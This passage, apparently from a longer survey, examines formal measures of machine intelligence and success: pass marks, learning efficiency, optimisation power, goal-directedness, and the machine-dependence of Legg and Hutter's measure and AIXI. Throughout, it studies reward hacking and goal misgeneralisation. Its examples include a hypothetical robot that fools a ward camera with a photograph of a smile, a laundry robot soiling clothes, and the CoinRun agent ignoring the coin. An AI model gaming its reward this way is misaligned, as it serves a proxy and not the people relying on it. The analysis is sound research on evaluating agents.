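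None of these rules changes what a single score measures. If B earned its perfect scores by holding photographs in front of cameras, a count of passes will include them just as a mean would.

### Pass marks and difficulty

In work on psychological testing, Hernández-Orallo (2014) makes a detailed case for pass marks. *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* starts from the C-test, in which a person or program continues a series of letters. A series is difficult if every program that generates it is long or slow. The examiner counts the correct answers at each level of difficulty and adds up the levels. When people took the test, they got very few series right from about level 8 upwards.

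Other researchers had described Legg and Hutter's measure as the C-test extended to agents that act. Hernández-Orallo disagrees. In a letter series, the program that generates the series is also the solution, so the complexity of the problem and the complexity of the answer are the same. In an interactive environment they can differ, as in Legg and Hutter's intricate world that always pays the maximum reward. Hernández-Orallo therefore defines difficulty by the policy that solves the task and not by the task's description. He first sets a pass mark of 1 − ε:

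$$\mathbb{A}^{[\epsilon]}(\pi,\mu) := \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathbf{E}[R(\pi,\mu)] \ge 1-\epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *R* is the result of agent π on task μ, between 0 and 1, and ε is the examiner's tolerance. The difficulty of a task is then the length *L* of the shortest program that passes:

$$\hbar^{[\epsilon]}(\mu) := \min\{\,L(\pi) : \mathbb{A}^{[\epsilon]}(\pi,\mu) = 1\,\}$$

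In one example, the pass mark is 0.9 and the simplest policy that reaches it has length 12, so the task has difficulty 12. A task that every policy passes has difficulty 1, and a task that no policy can pass has infinite difficulty.

The definition needs a pass mark because the obvious alternatives have odd consequences. Dividing each policy's length by its result and taking the smallest ratio can favor a policy that does badly. In Hernández-Orallo's illustration, a policy of length 1 with a result of 0.42 has a ratio of 2.38, which is lower than the 2.56 of a policy of length 2 with a result of 0.78. Requiring the best possible result would disqualify an excellent agent for a single small slip, and the difficulty would be that of the perfect policy.

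If a task's difficulty is the length in bits of the shortest program that can pass it, an agent whose program is 80 bits long cannot pass any task with a difficulty above 80. An examiner can therefore add up the share of tasks passed at each difficulty without giving harder tasks less weight, and the total will still be finite. The total is no longer guaranteed to be finite if difficulty also includes running time, because a very short program may pass a very difficult task by running for an enormous number of steps. Hernández-Orallo suggests limiting the number of steps.

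The pass mark applies to the expected result, so one lucky or unlucky attempt does not determine whether an agent passes. Legg and Hutter's game with the twenty banknotes, in which a sensible "Yes" in round 13 gets the player shot, shows the danger of judging by a single success. If the result is the share of notes the player keeps, or 0 if the player dies, and the questioner brings a gun to one game in a hundred, a player who always says "Yes" has an expected result of 0.99. A player who answers at random has an expected result of about 0.5, despite sometimes surviving a game with the gun. But if the questioner brings the gun to every game, the expected result of always saying "Yes" is 0, so this sensible choice can earn credit only if the task also includes games without the gun.

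### Checking a pass

*Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015) also allows success to be scored separately from reward. It describes Talon, a bottlenose dolphin in the Florida Keys. Researchers showed Talon two panels of dots and rewarded him for choosing the one with fewer, which helped him learn the task. The result is what the examiner records at the end of a trial, and it need not depend on the rewards. There may not be any rewards, since many animals will choose the larger pile of food without training.

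Keeping the result separate from the reward meets part of Soares's objection, if the examiner can check the result reliably. The dot task shows how a check can fail. Hernández-Orallo's version varies the size of the dots at random, because size should not matter. Suppose each dot's area is equally likely to be anything from zero to some maximum, and the panels have three dots and five. An animal that ignores number and always picks the panel with less ink will be right about 89% of the time. That is enough to pass if the pass mark is 0.8, but not if it is 0.9. If comparing ink takes a shorter program than counting, the task's difficulty at the lower mark is the difficulty of comparing ink, although the examiner believes the test is about number. The examiner could check whether the animal is comparing ink by separately scoring the trials in which the panel with fewer dots has more ink.

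Even a well-designed check needs many trials if an agent's average score is close to the passing threshold. Agent A in the ten-task example is 0.05 below the threshold of 0.8. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, an examiner needs about 600 trials of each task to establish a gap of that size with 95% confidence. Agent B's perfect scores are 0.2 above the threshold, so about 38 trials of each task are enough. An agent searching for an acceptable policy has the same problem, since it has to try each candidate often enough to know whether it passes. Hernández-Orallo therefore includes the effort of verifying a policy in the difficulty of finding it.

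### Learning efficiency

Under pass-or-fail scoring, an agent that has just learned a task gets the same result as one that was built with the answer. In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. By this definition, a child who learned the rules of chess last week may be more intelligent than a chess program with a large library of openings, even if the program plays better.

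In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Joseph Chen describes this idea as assuming unlimited data and computing power, so that only the learning algorithm differs between agents. That reading is doubtful, because measuring a learner's efficiency requires counting the data and computing power it used. Chen also objects that children learn faster than adults, so the idea would imply that human intelligence declines with age. A defender could accept this for some kinds of learning and add that adults do better at many tasks because they know more.

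Chen's stronger objection is that learning does not proceed at a constant rate. Suppose learner A needs 10 lessons to reach 90% accuracy and 100 to reach 95%, while learner B needs 40 and 50. A is four times as efficient if having the skill means 90% accuracy, but B is twice as efficient if it means 95%. A measure of efficiency therefore needs a pass mark too.

A measure of learning efficiency also needs a sound test of the skill. In the hospital ward with the camera, one robot might discover after two attempts that it can show the camera a photograph of a smile, while another takes twenty attempts to learn how to cheer up the patients. If passing means getting a smile on camera, the first robot has learned ten times as efficiently. The number of attempts measures how quickly a learner finds a way to pass, even if that way isn't the intended one.

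### Prediction and gain

Chen also rejects reward maximisation as a definition of intelligence. His example is the Stanford marshmallow experiment, in which children could have more marshmallows if they waited. An examiner who judges reward moment by moment would rate the child who eats at once as more intelligent. If the examiner waits until the end, they can't tell whether a child who did better planned ahead or was lucky. Children who dislike marshmallows would also get low scores for reasons unrelated to intelligence. Comparing people with machines raises a similar problem, because a person playing a puzzle game may care more about enjoying it than about the points that the machine maximises.

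The objection that a measure favours greedy agents does not apply to Υ, which adds up reward over the whole interaction. In Legg and Hutter's playground slide example, Υ therefore favours the agent that climbs the slide. Luck also matters less across many environments than in one experiment. The objection about preferences is harder to answer, since Υ also gives a lower score to an agent that passes up reward because it prefers something else.

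Chen discusses Legg and Hutter's definition under a separate heading, adaptation to environments, and finds it too broad. Some viruses can infect several species, and tardigrades survive freezing and high pressure, but few people would call them intelligent. This objection is stronger against the informal wording than against the formula, because surviving the cold scores highly only in environments that reward it, and Υ covers many that do not.

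Chen's alternative defines intelligence as "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". Two people may both foresee rain, but only one takes an umbrella, and a weather-forecasting system predicts rain without acting on it. Chen calls the ability to benefit from a prediction gainability. It consists of thinking of possible actions and judging which of the resulting states would be better. In another of his examples, two people predict a good olive harvest equally well. One cuts down on olive oil until the price falls, while the other gains more by reserving the local oil presses cheaply and renting them out at harvest time.

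Chen also distinguishes spontaneous prediction, such as planning a route, from reactive prediction, such as jumping out of the way of a truck. He would test both people and machines in a simulated world. To test a laundry robot, the examiner would ask it when to hang the clothes out and bring them in, compare its answers with the simulated weather, and measure how wet the clothes ended up.

Unlike a single total of reward, this test can distinguish a robot that misjudged the weather from one that foresaw the rain but left the clothes outside. However, it produces two numbers, so ranking robots requires a rule for combining them. A robot can also game the second number by never washing the clothes, which leaves them dry. Chen requires the benefit to come from the prediction, but a moisture reading is not enough to tell whether it did.

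Chen holds that the subject's own values determine what counts as a benefit. The reward-seeking robot in the ward correctly predicts that a photograph will bring it reward, and then collects the reward. By its own values it has predicted well and benefited from the prediction, so it should score highly under Chen's definition even though no patient is happier. Chen describes a similar failure when he criticises reward maximisation: a laundry robot rewarded for cleaning dirty clothes might deliberately soil clean ones. Adding prediction to the definition does not rule this out, because the robot needs accurate predictions to do it.

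### The improbability of an outcome

Another way to score success is to ask how hard it would be to do as well by chance. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, takes the set of possible outcomes, ranks them by a preference ordering, and counts how many are at least as good as the one that happened. If *Y* is the set of outcomes and *x* is the actual one, its optimisation power in bits is

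$$\mathrm{OP}(x) := -\log_2 \frac{|\{\,y \in Y : y \text{ is at least as good as } x\,\}|}{|Y|}$$

An outcome has 10 bits if only 1 in 1,024 possible outcomes is at least as good, and 19.9 bits if only one in a million is. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of the second-best outcome out of eight, which has 2 bits because two of the eight are at least that good.

The formula uses only a ranking, so an examiner does not need to decide how much better one outcome is than another. But this loses information, because the second-best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits whether it is almost as good as the best or far worse.

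*How to measure optimisation power* questions whether the definition is rigorous, since it is unclear what counts as a random try. The choice can change the score a great deal. Suppose a patient recovers after treatment, and only 1 in 1,024 possible states of the patient's body is at least as healthy. If a random try means picking one of those states at random, the recovery has 10 bits. But if half of all such patients recover without treatment, a comparison with doing nothing gives it 1 bit. A later summary of Yudkowsky's post uses the second comparison, measuring how improbable the outcome would be without the optimising process. "Towards Measures of Optimisation" leaves the choice open by including a default distribution, which can represent either doing nothing or taking some standard action.

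A high score also doesn't prove that anything was optimising. Winning a lottery at odds of one in a million scores about 20 bits. A comment under Yudkowsky's post points out that if any optimiser in a given situation would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence *against* an optimiser, even though it would happen by chance only once in 1,024 times.

Unlike Υ, this measure can refer directly to states of the world, and the agent doesn't need to receive any signal. But someone has to choose how to rank the states. Suppose the ward has 1,024 equally likely states, and the robot puts up its photograph. If states are ranked by the camera image, and no other state produces as good a picture, the outcome has 10 bits. If they are ranked by the patients' moods, and 768 of the states are at least as good, it has about 0.4 bits. Both figures are correct for their rankings, but only the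 second relates to what the hospital wanted.

### Reaching a target despite disturbances

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) requires success to be reliable, unlike a lottery win, which would probably not recur if someone reran the draw. It defines an optimising system as a physical process in which some part of the world moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations, from a wide range of starting points, which Flint calls the basin, and "despite perturbations" along the way. The definition does not mention reward, utility or belief. A closely related concept in the mathematics of dynamical systems is the attractor, a set of states that a system approaches from many starting points and returns to after a small push.

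An examiner can test robustness by disturbing an agent during a task and seeing whether it recovers. Suppose one robot tidies a room in 95 out of 100 trials when left alone, but in only 40 out of 100 when someone moves the furniture halfway through. Another succeeds in 80 trials when left alone and 78 when disturbed. The first robot has the higher average in an undisturbed test, but the second is more robust. The better choice depends on how often people move the furniture.

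Robustness of this kind does not require much intelligence. A ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl from any point on the rim and rolls back if someone nudges it. Bacteria spread through a population despite many obstacles. Flint's definition concerns one kind of world, whereas Legg and Hutter measure how well an agent copes when it does not know which of many worlds it is in. To turn robustness into a measure of intelligence, an examiner would also have to vary the task and find some way to give the agent each new target.

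The target in Flint's definition is whatever the system tends towards, which may not be what anyone intended. If a nurse knocks over the photograph of a smile that the robot has placed in front of the ward's camera, the robot may put it back up, and if a cleaner moves the camera, the robot may move the photograph to match. The robot and ward together are then an optimising system whose target is a smile on camera. This system may well be more robust than one in which the robot cheers people up, because a patient may stop smiling on a bad day. An examiner who disturbed the robot would discover its target only by looking at what it restored, not by just noting that it had recovered.

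*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes this kind of error in CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the trained agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it ran to the end of the level and often ignored the coin. Nobody had tampered with the reward, and it correctly represented the intended goal, but the agent had learned to do something that earned the reward in training and was not the same as getting the coin. The experiment is some years old and used small game-playing networks, so it shows that such errors can happen but not how common they are in current systems.

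### Measuring which goal an agent pursues

An agent can be competent at the wrong thing, so it would be useful to measure what it is trying to do. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a way to do this in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute a goal to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. In their measure, a system is goal-directed towards a utility function *U* to the extent that assuming it optimises *U* predicts its decisions better than chance does.

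To turn a utility function into predictions, MacDermott and colleagues consider agents at every level of competence. For each level of expected utility that is possible, they take the most random policy that achieves it, so as not to assume anything else about the agent. They then pick whichever of these policies best predicts the behaviour of the real policy π:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) := \max_{\pi'} \; \mathbf{E}_\pi \Big[ \sum_{D} \Big( \log \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|} \Big) \Big]$$

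MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. *D* is a decision, Pa<sub>*D*</sub> is the information available when the agent makes it, and |dom(*D*)| is the number of options. The second logarithm is the score of a forecaster who gives every option the same probability.

In one example, a mouse is in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, on the left or right with equal probability. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives it an 80% chance of doing so and has an average log score of −0.50. Guessing at random has a log score of −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has a goal-directedness of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. Doubling the utility of cheese changes neither mouse's goal-directedness. If a mouse's movements cannot affect whether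 it gets cheese, its goal-directedness is 0.

This measure can express the error in CoinRun. Take a simplified version in which the agent sees where the coin is and then goes either left or right. Suppose that training has produced an agent that always goes right:

| Levels with the coin on the left | Levels in which the agent gets the coin | Goal-directedness towards the coin | Goal-directedness towards the right-hand end |
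|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.69 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

When the coin is always on the right, neither the success rate nor the measure can distinguish the two goals. When it is on the left in 10% of levels, the agent's success rate is still above a pass mark of 0.8, but its behaviour fits the goal of reaching the right-hand end better than the goal of getting the coin. In the last row, the agent never gets the coin but scores 0.69 towards that goal. MacDermott and colleagues accept this result because an agent that misses a target every time is unlikely to be doing so by accident. They mention that agents that do worse than chance could be given a negative score, which here would be −0.69.

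Unlike a success rate, the measure can also fall when a task becomes easier. MacDermott and colleagues tested it in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which an agent has to reach a goal without being blown over a cliff. As they made an agent's moves more random, its goal-directedness fell towards 0. When they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, agents that were optimal for the larger goal scored lower on goal-directedness towards it. More policies do well when the goal is larger, so success is weaker evidence that an agent is pursuing it. The score stayed high when they instead searched for the utility function that best fitted the behaviour. The agents always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted their moves better than the real one did.

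In the ward, if the robot's actions affect its reward only through the camera image, a theorem by MacDermott and colleagues implies that the robot will appear at least as goal-directed towards the image as towards the reward. An evaluator could therefore compare the image with the patients' moods as possible goals, without access to the reward signal. The comparison works only if the evaluator thinks of both and tests situations in which they differ. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the score may be misleadingly low if nobody measures the variable that the agent is pursuing. A high score can also be uninformative, because any agent that never acts at random is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions. The method also requires running different policies in the environment, and MacDermott and colleagues expect the calculation to be impractical for large problems.

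Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. One of their less serious counterexamples is a mouse in a maze without cheese, where no behaviour is better than any other at getting cheese. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives every policy a score of 0 here. Rajcic and Søgaard object that 0 is then also the highest available score, so all behaviour is equally directed towards the cheese. But if the score measures evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues say it does, every policy should score 0, because nothing a mouse does in a maze without cheese is evidence that it wants cheese.

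Their objection about the precision of goals is harder to dismiss. A tennis player may want to win a match, or to win it by a certain margin, and every win by that margin fits both descriptions. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. More experiments can rule out some of these goals, but some more detailed description will always fit the same behaviour. In CliffWorld, for example, the narrower goal scored higher than the goal the agents had been optimised for.

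Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that compete for the same cheese. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the answer depends on what the first mouse expects the second to do. MacDermott and colleagues' diagrams do not allow such circular influence. Methods from game theory do, but they require further assumptions, such as whether the mice are cooperating, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

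Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score describes how well a formal model fits a system. This is close to Dennett's view, on which MacDermott and colleagues built their measure, and it still allows useful comparisons between specified goals. Rajcic and Søgaard see promise in a more recent method, by Tom Everitt and co-workers, that separates willingness to pursue a goal from the ability to reach it. The evaluator measures an agent's abilities in controlled settings, works out how well an agent with those abilities could do on the whole task, and compares this with what the agent actually does. If a robot's abilities would allow it to cheer up nine patients in ten but it cheers up only three, lack of skill does not explain the shortfall, and the evaluator has reason to look for something else the robot is doing.

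## Choosing the environments and how much each counts

The overall ranking of agents depends on the choice of environments and their weights, whatever rule an examiner uses to score an agent in each one. In Υ, each extra bit needed to describe a goal halves the weight of the environment that rewards it.

### How much a complicated goal counts

Suppose two environments simulate the same house. One rewards the agent when the kitchen light is on, and the other rewards it when everyone in the house is content. If contentment takes 100 more bits to specify than the light being on, the second environment has about 8 × 10<sup>−31</sup> times the weight of the first. As with the hospital ward, an agent could ignore the second environment and lose almost nothing from its score.

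Complicated goals can count for more as a group than they do individually. There are 2<sup>100</sup> strings of 100 bits, so a huge number of reward rules could be about 100 bits longer than the rule for the light, and together they might hold a noticeable share of the weight. But most of them would be arbitrary rules that nobody cares about, so a good total score across the group would be little evidence of good performance on the few that people care about.

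Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, estimate that about 16 environments with a complexity of 4 bits or less hold about 95% of the weight. The count can't be exact, because each of those environments has a weight of at least 1/16, so 16 of them would use up all the weight. But the weight can be that concentrated. On a machine with exactly one environment of each complexity, the four simplest hold 94% of it. An agent that is perfect up to 20 bits and useless beyond that would score 0.999999 on this machine, while an agent with a value of 0.9 in every environment would score 0.9, yet Hernández-Orallo and Dowe doubt that the first agent is more intelligent.

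*Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) questions the use of Occam's razor to weight environments. In Solomonoff's prediction problem, programs are possible answers, so it makes sense to prefer short ones. But an intelligence test uses programs as questions, and longer ones are generally harder, so arguably they should count more. Hibbard concedes that if there are infinitely many environments and their weights have a finite total, the weights must eventually shrink towards zero. He also accepts that one might want to weight environments by their probability, and that coin tosses produce short programs more often than long ones.

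Legg and Hutter could reply that an agent needs a general ability to learn to score highly, and that this ability would also help with complicated goals. Υ doesn't depend on how much computation an agent uses, but it does depend on how quickly the agent learns from data. If the available reward halves every cycle, for example, an agent that takes ten cycles to work out the rule has missed 99.9% of it. Legg and Hutter also cite theorems on AIXI's performance in prediction, classification and several other kinds of problem, and conclude that agents with very high universal intelligence are "extremely powerful and general".

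This conclusion does not follow for every agent with a score close to AIXI's. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies a version of Υ with discounted rewards and describes an agent that looks up AIXI's choices in a table for the first *k* steps, then repeats a single action forever. If each step counts half as much as the one before, a table covering 20 steps brings the agent's score within a millionth of AIXI's, although the agent never responds to anything it observes after step 20. Nobody could build such a table in practice, but the example shows that an agent can have a nearly perfect score and still behave very poorly later.

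### Changing the reference machine

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. Suppose environments A and B have complexities of 2 and 6 bits on one reference machine, and 6 and 2 bits on another. Two agents have opposite strengths:

| Agent | Value in A | Value in B | Score on first machine | Score on second machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.227 | 0.039 |
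| Second agent | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.039 | 0.227 |

The agents behave identically in both tests, but changing the machine reverses their order.

Legg and Hutter's partial defence is that any universal machine can run another's programs if it first receives a translation program, so changing machines adds at most the length of the translator to any complexity. For a string with a complexity of a trillion bits, a 100-bit translator hardly matters. But a difference of 100 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about 10<sup>30</sup>, and even the 4-bit differences in the example change the weights by a factor of 16. Such differences are large relative to the short programs of the environments that dominate Υ.

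Hibbard shows how far someone could exploit this freedom. He constructs a machine that runs one chosen environment when it receives the one-bit program "1". To run any other environment, a program must begin with a long string of zeros. The chosen environment then has weight 1/2, and the total weight of the others can be as small as one likes.

Suppose chess gets half the weight and every other program must begin with eleven zeros. The other environments then have a total weight below 0.0005. If Deep Blue has a value of 0.9 at chess, it scores at least 0.45. A general learner with a value of 0.1 at chess scores at most about 0.05, however well it does at everything else. This reverses Legg and Hutter's ranking of Deep Blue below a crude general learner. The same method could give half the weight to a household's contentment, or to a photograph of smiling faces. Hibbard concludes that the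 measure needs a constraint on the machine to prevent bias towards particular environments.

Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the choice of machine can change how agents rank. They suggest limiting the machine's complexity, for instance by restricting its number of states and symbols. They expect that switching between simple machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents, and report that the order of their simple example agents did not change much across natural choices of machine. But they do not prove that the difference would be small, and researchers have not agreed on what makes a machine natural.

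Markus Müller tried to find objective weights for the machines by imagining a random walk among them, in which a move to another machine is more likely if the translator between the two is short. If the walk settled into stable proportions, those could serve as the weights. Leike and Hutter report that no such stable distribution exists.

The letter-series C-test uses only questions for which one explanation is much simpler than any other. A modest change of reference machine is then less likely to change the correct answer, but an examiner still has to decide how much each question should count.

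### Bad priors and AIXI's claim to optimality

AIXI also uses a reference machine to set its initial beliefs about which environment it is in. Leike and Hutter prove that a bad choice of reference machine can make AIXI behave almost arbitrarily badly.

Their *indifference prior* applies to an agent that cares only about its first *m* steps. Every program on the machine begins with *m* bits that scramble the agent's actions. With one step and two actions, left and right, half the weight goes to programs that swap the actions and half to programs that do not. If the original environment gives a reward of 1 for going left and 0 for going right, both actions now have an expected reward of 0.5. The same happens over *m* steps, so every policy has the same score. This machine is unnatural, since its shortest program is longer than *m* bits and anyone who extends the agent's lifetime has to redesign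 the machine.

The *dogmatic prior* works for agents without a fixed lifetime too. Leike and Hutter pick any computable policy π, such as doing nothing, and construct an environment that behaves like AIXI's usual blend of environments as long as the agent follows π. At the first deviation, it sends the agent to "hell", where the reward is 0 forever. They then mix this environment into AIXI's prior so heavily that its share of the agent's belief is

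$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}$$

where ε can be any small positive number. With ε = 0.01, AIXI is about 99% sure that a deviation would lead to hell. If values run from 0 to 1, deviating is worth at most about 0.0099. AIXI will therefore keep following π as long as it expects π to be worth more than 0.01 under its usual prior. It never learns that the threat is empty, because the two hypotheses predict exactly the same observations until it deviates.

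In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, for example, π might predict only every third bit correctly. With a suitable dogmatic prior, AIXI copies π and averages a reward of 1/3 per step, while random guessing averages 1/2. Pure prediction is less vulnerable to a bad choice of machine, because a predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed, while an agent sees only the consequences of its own actions. The evidence therefore corrects the predictor's prior, and changing the machine adds at most a constant to the bound on its errors.

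These results apply to the score as well as to the agent. If AIXI uses a dogmatic prior and the examiner uses an ordinary one, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. An examiner can also rig the measure against a given AIXI by giving 99% of the weight to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99. Conversely, for any computable policy, including doing nothing, an examiner can choose weights that bring its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter therefore call the measure "entirely subjective", whereas Legg and Hutter had listed objectivity among its properties.

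AIXI is also claimed to be Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter prove that *every* policy has this property. For any rival that seems to do better, they take a point where the two policies choose different actions and construct an environment that leads there. That environment then gives full reward forever for the original policy's choice and none for the rival's. Together with Hibbard's construction, this implies that changing the machine can reverse the ranking of any two deterministic agents that ever act differently.

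The theorem that Legg and Hutter cite on AIXI's convergence to optimal performance offers less support than it seemed to. Leike and Hutter point out that it does not apply to the class of all computable environments, because no single agent can learn to perform optimally in all of them. The theorem holds for a Bayesian agent that looks further and further ahead and considers only ergodic Markov decision processes, where it can always recover from a mistake. AIXI considers many other environments, and without further assumptions about the universal Turing machine used to weight them, it is not guaranteed to do well even in these simpler ones.

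Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI has no remaining nontrivial optimality property that is independent of the machine. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy correctly, but not those of actions it never tries. They still allow that AIXI may serve as a gold standard relative to a chosen machine. They prove that terrible machines exist, but not that an ordinary programming language would be one.

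Requiring a short translator between the examiner's machine and a standard one would not necessarily exclude the terrible machines. For ε = 0.01, the machine with the dogmatic prior needs at most 7 extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. The bound on the extra bits needed in the other direction depends partly on the length of the policy's description, which can be short for a policy such as doing nothing. Someone would also have to choose the standard machine.

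More exploration can help the agent. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp explores enough that its average shortfall from the optimum tends to zero on any machine, but it must sometimes take actions that it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous. An agent can also bring its average shortfall to zero by falling into a trap where nothing earns reward, since every action there is optimal. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions another remedy, Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were the real one. With either remedy, the examiner still has to choose a machine to score the agent.

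### Giving every environment equal weight

Weighting all environments equally to avoid favouritism can give every agent the same score. Hibbard proves this for a finite set of environments; equal weighting is impossible for an infinite one. His set contains all finite state machines with a given number of internal states, and he requires that an environment never return to an earlier state during the test. Every agent's score is then the average of the possible rewards.

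Suppose the rewards are 0 and 1. For every environment that gives a reward of 1 for going left in a certain state, another is identical except that it gives 0. The two behave identically until the agent goes left in that state, so it cannot know beforehand which one it is in. Learning this afterwards does not help, because the state never recurs. Every choice therefore has an average reward of 0.5, and AIXI does no better than an agent that acts at random.

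This result is a version of the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved for optimisation algorithms in 1997. Critics had argued that the original theorem made universal intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that it does not apply to Υ, because Υ weights environments unequally, and Hibbard's result is consistent with that reply. His result also shows that a measure of intelligence has to favour some environments over others, since intelligence is no help if the past is no guide to the future.

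Hibbard argues that the real universe never repeats a state, because of the second law of thermodynamics, but that people can still predict it because new situations resemble old ones. He therefore proposes writing test environments in an ordinary programming language, with numbers for actions and observations, so that similar actions tend to have similar results. Upper and lower limits on program length would keep the set finite and stop a few tiny programs from dominating the score. The design is deliberately biased towards environments that resemble the physical world.

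Hernández-Orallo and Dowe agree that a lower limit on the complexity of environments would make the choice of machine matter less, but they see no clear way to set it. Excluding simple environments would also make it hard to test agents of low ability, and large environments usually take longer to give a reliable result.

### Environments that tell agents apart

Legg and Hutter describe a complex environment that always gives the maximum reward. Every agent gets the same score in it, but it has little weight. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe point out that a simpler version, which repeats one observation and one reward forever, has a very short program and is likely to have a large weight on many machines.

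Environments that always give the maximum reward do not change the order of agents, but they shrink the differences between their scores. Suppose such environments hold 60% of the total weight, and two agents average 0.8 and 0.4 in the rest. Their overall scores are 0.92 and 0.76, so a gap of 0.4 shrinks to 0.16. An examiner who samples environments according to these weights would also spend most of the test learning nothing about the agents. Environments that give rewards at random are equally useless for comparing agents.

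Hernández-Orallo and Dowe want test environments to distinguish between agents, react promptly and be balanced in their expected scores, so that it makes sense to combine the results. To meet the first requirement, they define a *reward-sensitive* environment. At every point, the agent must have at least two sequences of actions, no longer than some limit *n*, that lead to different total rewards. This rules out an environment that gives a reward of 1 after the first action and 0 forever after, although that environment respects Legg and Hutter's cap on total reward. It also rules out many board games, such as draughts, where a player may reach a position in which every move loses. An examiner could fix this by giving more points for losing in 45 moves than in 25.

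They considered requiring that an agent always be able to recover from its mistakes, but rejected this because recovery is often impossible in real environments and because unlimited chances to recover would encourage less careful behaviour. Their definition allows environments where an agent can make a mistake it can never undo, provided that its actions still have some effect on its reward.

Requiring reward sensitivity excludes the hells in Leike and Hutter's proofs, where nothing the agent does can affect its reward. Someone could still rig the weights, because an environment that gives a reward of 0.01 for one action and 0 for another satisfies the definition and is almost as bad as a hell. A test made up entirely of reward-sensitive environments may also miss the differences between agents that an evaluator cares about. For example, it would give the reward seeker and the faithful agent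 the same score if it left out the ward with the camera.

### Rescaling rewards when an interaction can end

An examiner who combines different environments may want to put their rewards on a common scale. Adding the same number to every reward, or multiplying every reward by a positive number, normally doesn't change the best policy. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) shows that this fails when the agent can die, which the paper defines as receiving no more perceptions and taking no more actions.

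They prove that, for an agent that maximises total reward, death is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is always 0. An agent that knows its environment will try to avoid death if rewards range from 0 to 1, and seek it if they range from −1 to 0. Suppose an agent can end the interaction now or continue for ten steps at 0.6 per step. Continuing is worth 6 and ending is worth 0. If the examiner subtracts 1 from every reward, continuing is worth −4 but ending is still worth 0, so ending is now better. If the examiner also subtracts 1 for each of the ten steps the agent misses, ending is worth −10, and continuing is better again.

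Hernández-Orallo and Dowe avoid the problem by assuming that no sequence of actions can stop an environment. AIXI's blend, however, includes environments that may stop. Martin and colleagues prove that the longer AIXI survives, the lower its estimate of the chance of dying on its current course, whatever the true risk. It may still assign a high probability of death to other courses of action, and a reward scale that treats death as better than staying alive could lead it to try them.

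## Scoring an agent that is part of its environment

Every environment in the sum for Υ lies outside the agent, whatever weights an examiner chooses. The environment receives actions and sends perceptions, but it cannot overheat the agent, read its memory or switch it off. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) mentions a common comparison between such an agent and someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe that the game is simulating them. But a real agent runs on hardware that obeys the same physics as everything around it. Soares also objects that Legg and Hutter's measure is undefined wherever the world does not divide cleanly into an agent and an environment.

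### The Heating Up game

Soares illustrates the problem with a box that contains ten prizes. An agent can take one prize with an ordinary action, *P*. It can also crack the box open and take all ten with another action, *X*, but it must first reverse a hash, which means finding an input that a scrambling function turns into a given output. This takes a lot of computation, which produces heat. If a thermometer in the box detects too much heat from the agent, the box destroys all its prizes, whatever the agent does next.

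Suppose three robots play the game:

| Robot | How it chooses | Action | Overheats? | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious robot | Ignores the hash | *P* | No | 1 |
| Brute-force robot | Tries every input | *X* | Yes | 0 |
| Efficient robot | Uses a shortcut | *X* | No | 10 |

Legg and Hutter's definition of an agent leaves out how it reaches its answers. If the brute-force robot and the efficient robot would give the same answers to every history, they count as the same agent, and every environment in Υ must give them the same expected reward. An environment could return nothing for *X*, which is correct for one robot, or ten prizes, which is correct for the other, but it can't do both. Counting each prize as 0.1 would keep the total reward within the cap, but it wouldn't solve this problem.

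Making temperature part of the action would not help either. Nothing in the definition connects an agent's temperature with the work it takes to find *X*, so the set of possible agents would include one that immediately answers *X* while staying cool. Real robots would be compared with an agent that no one could build.

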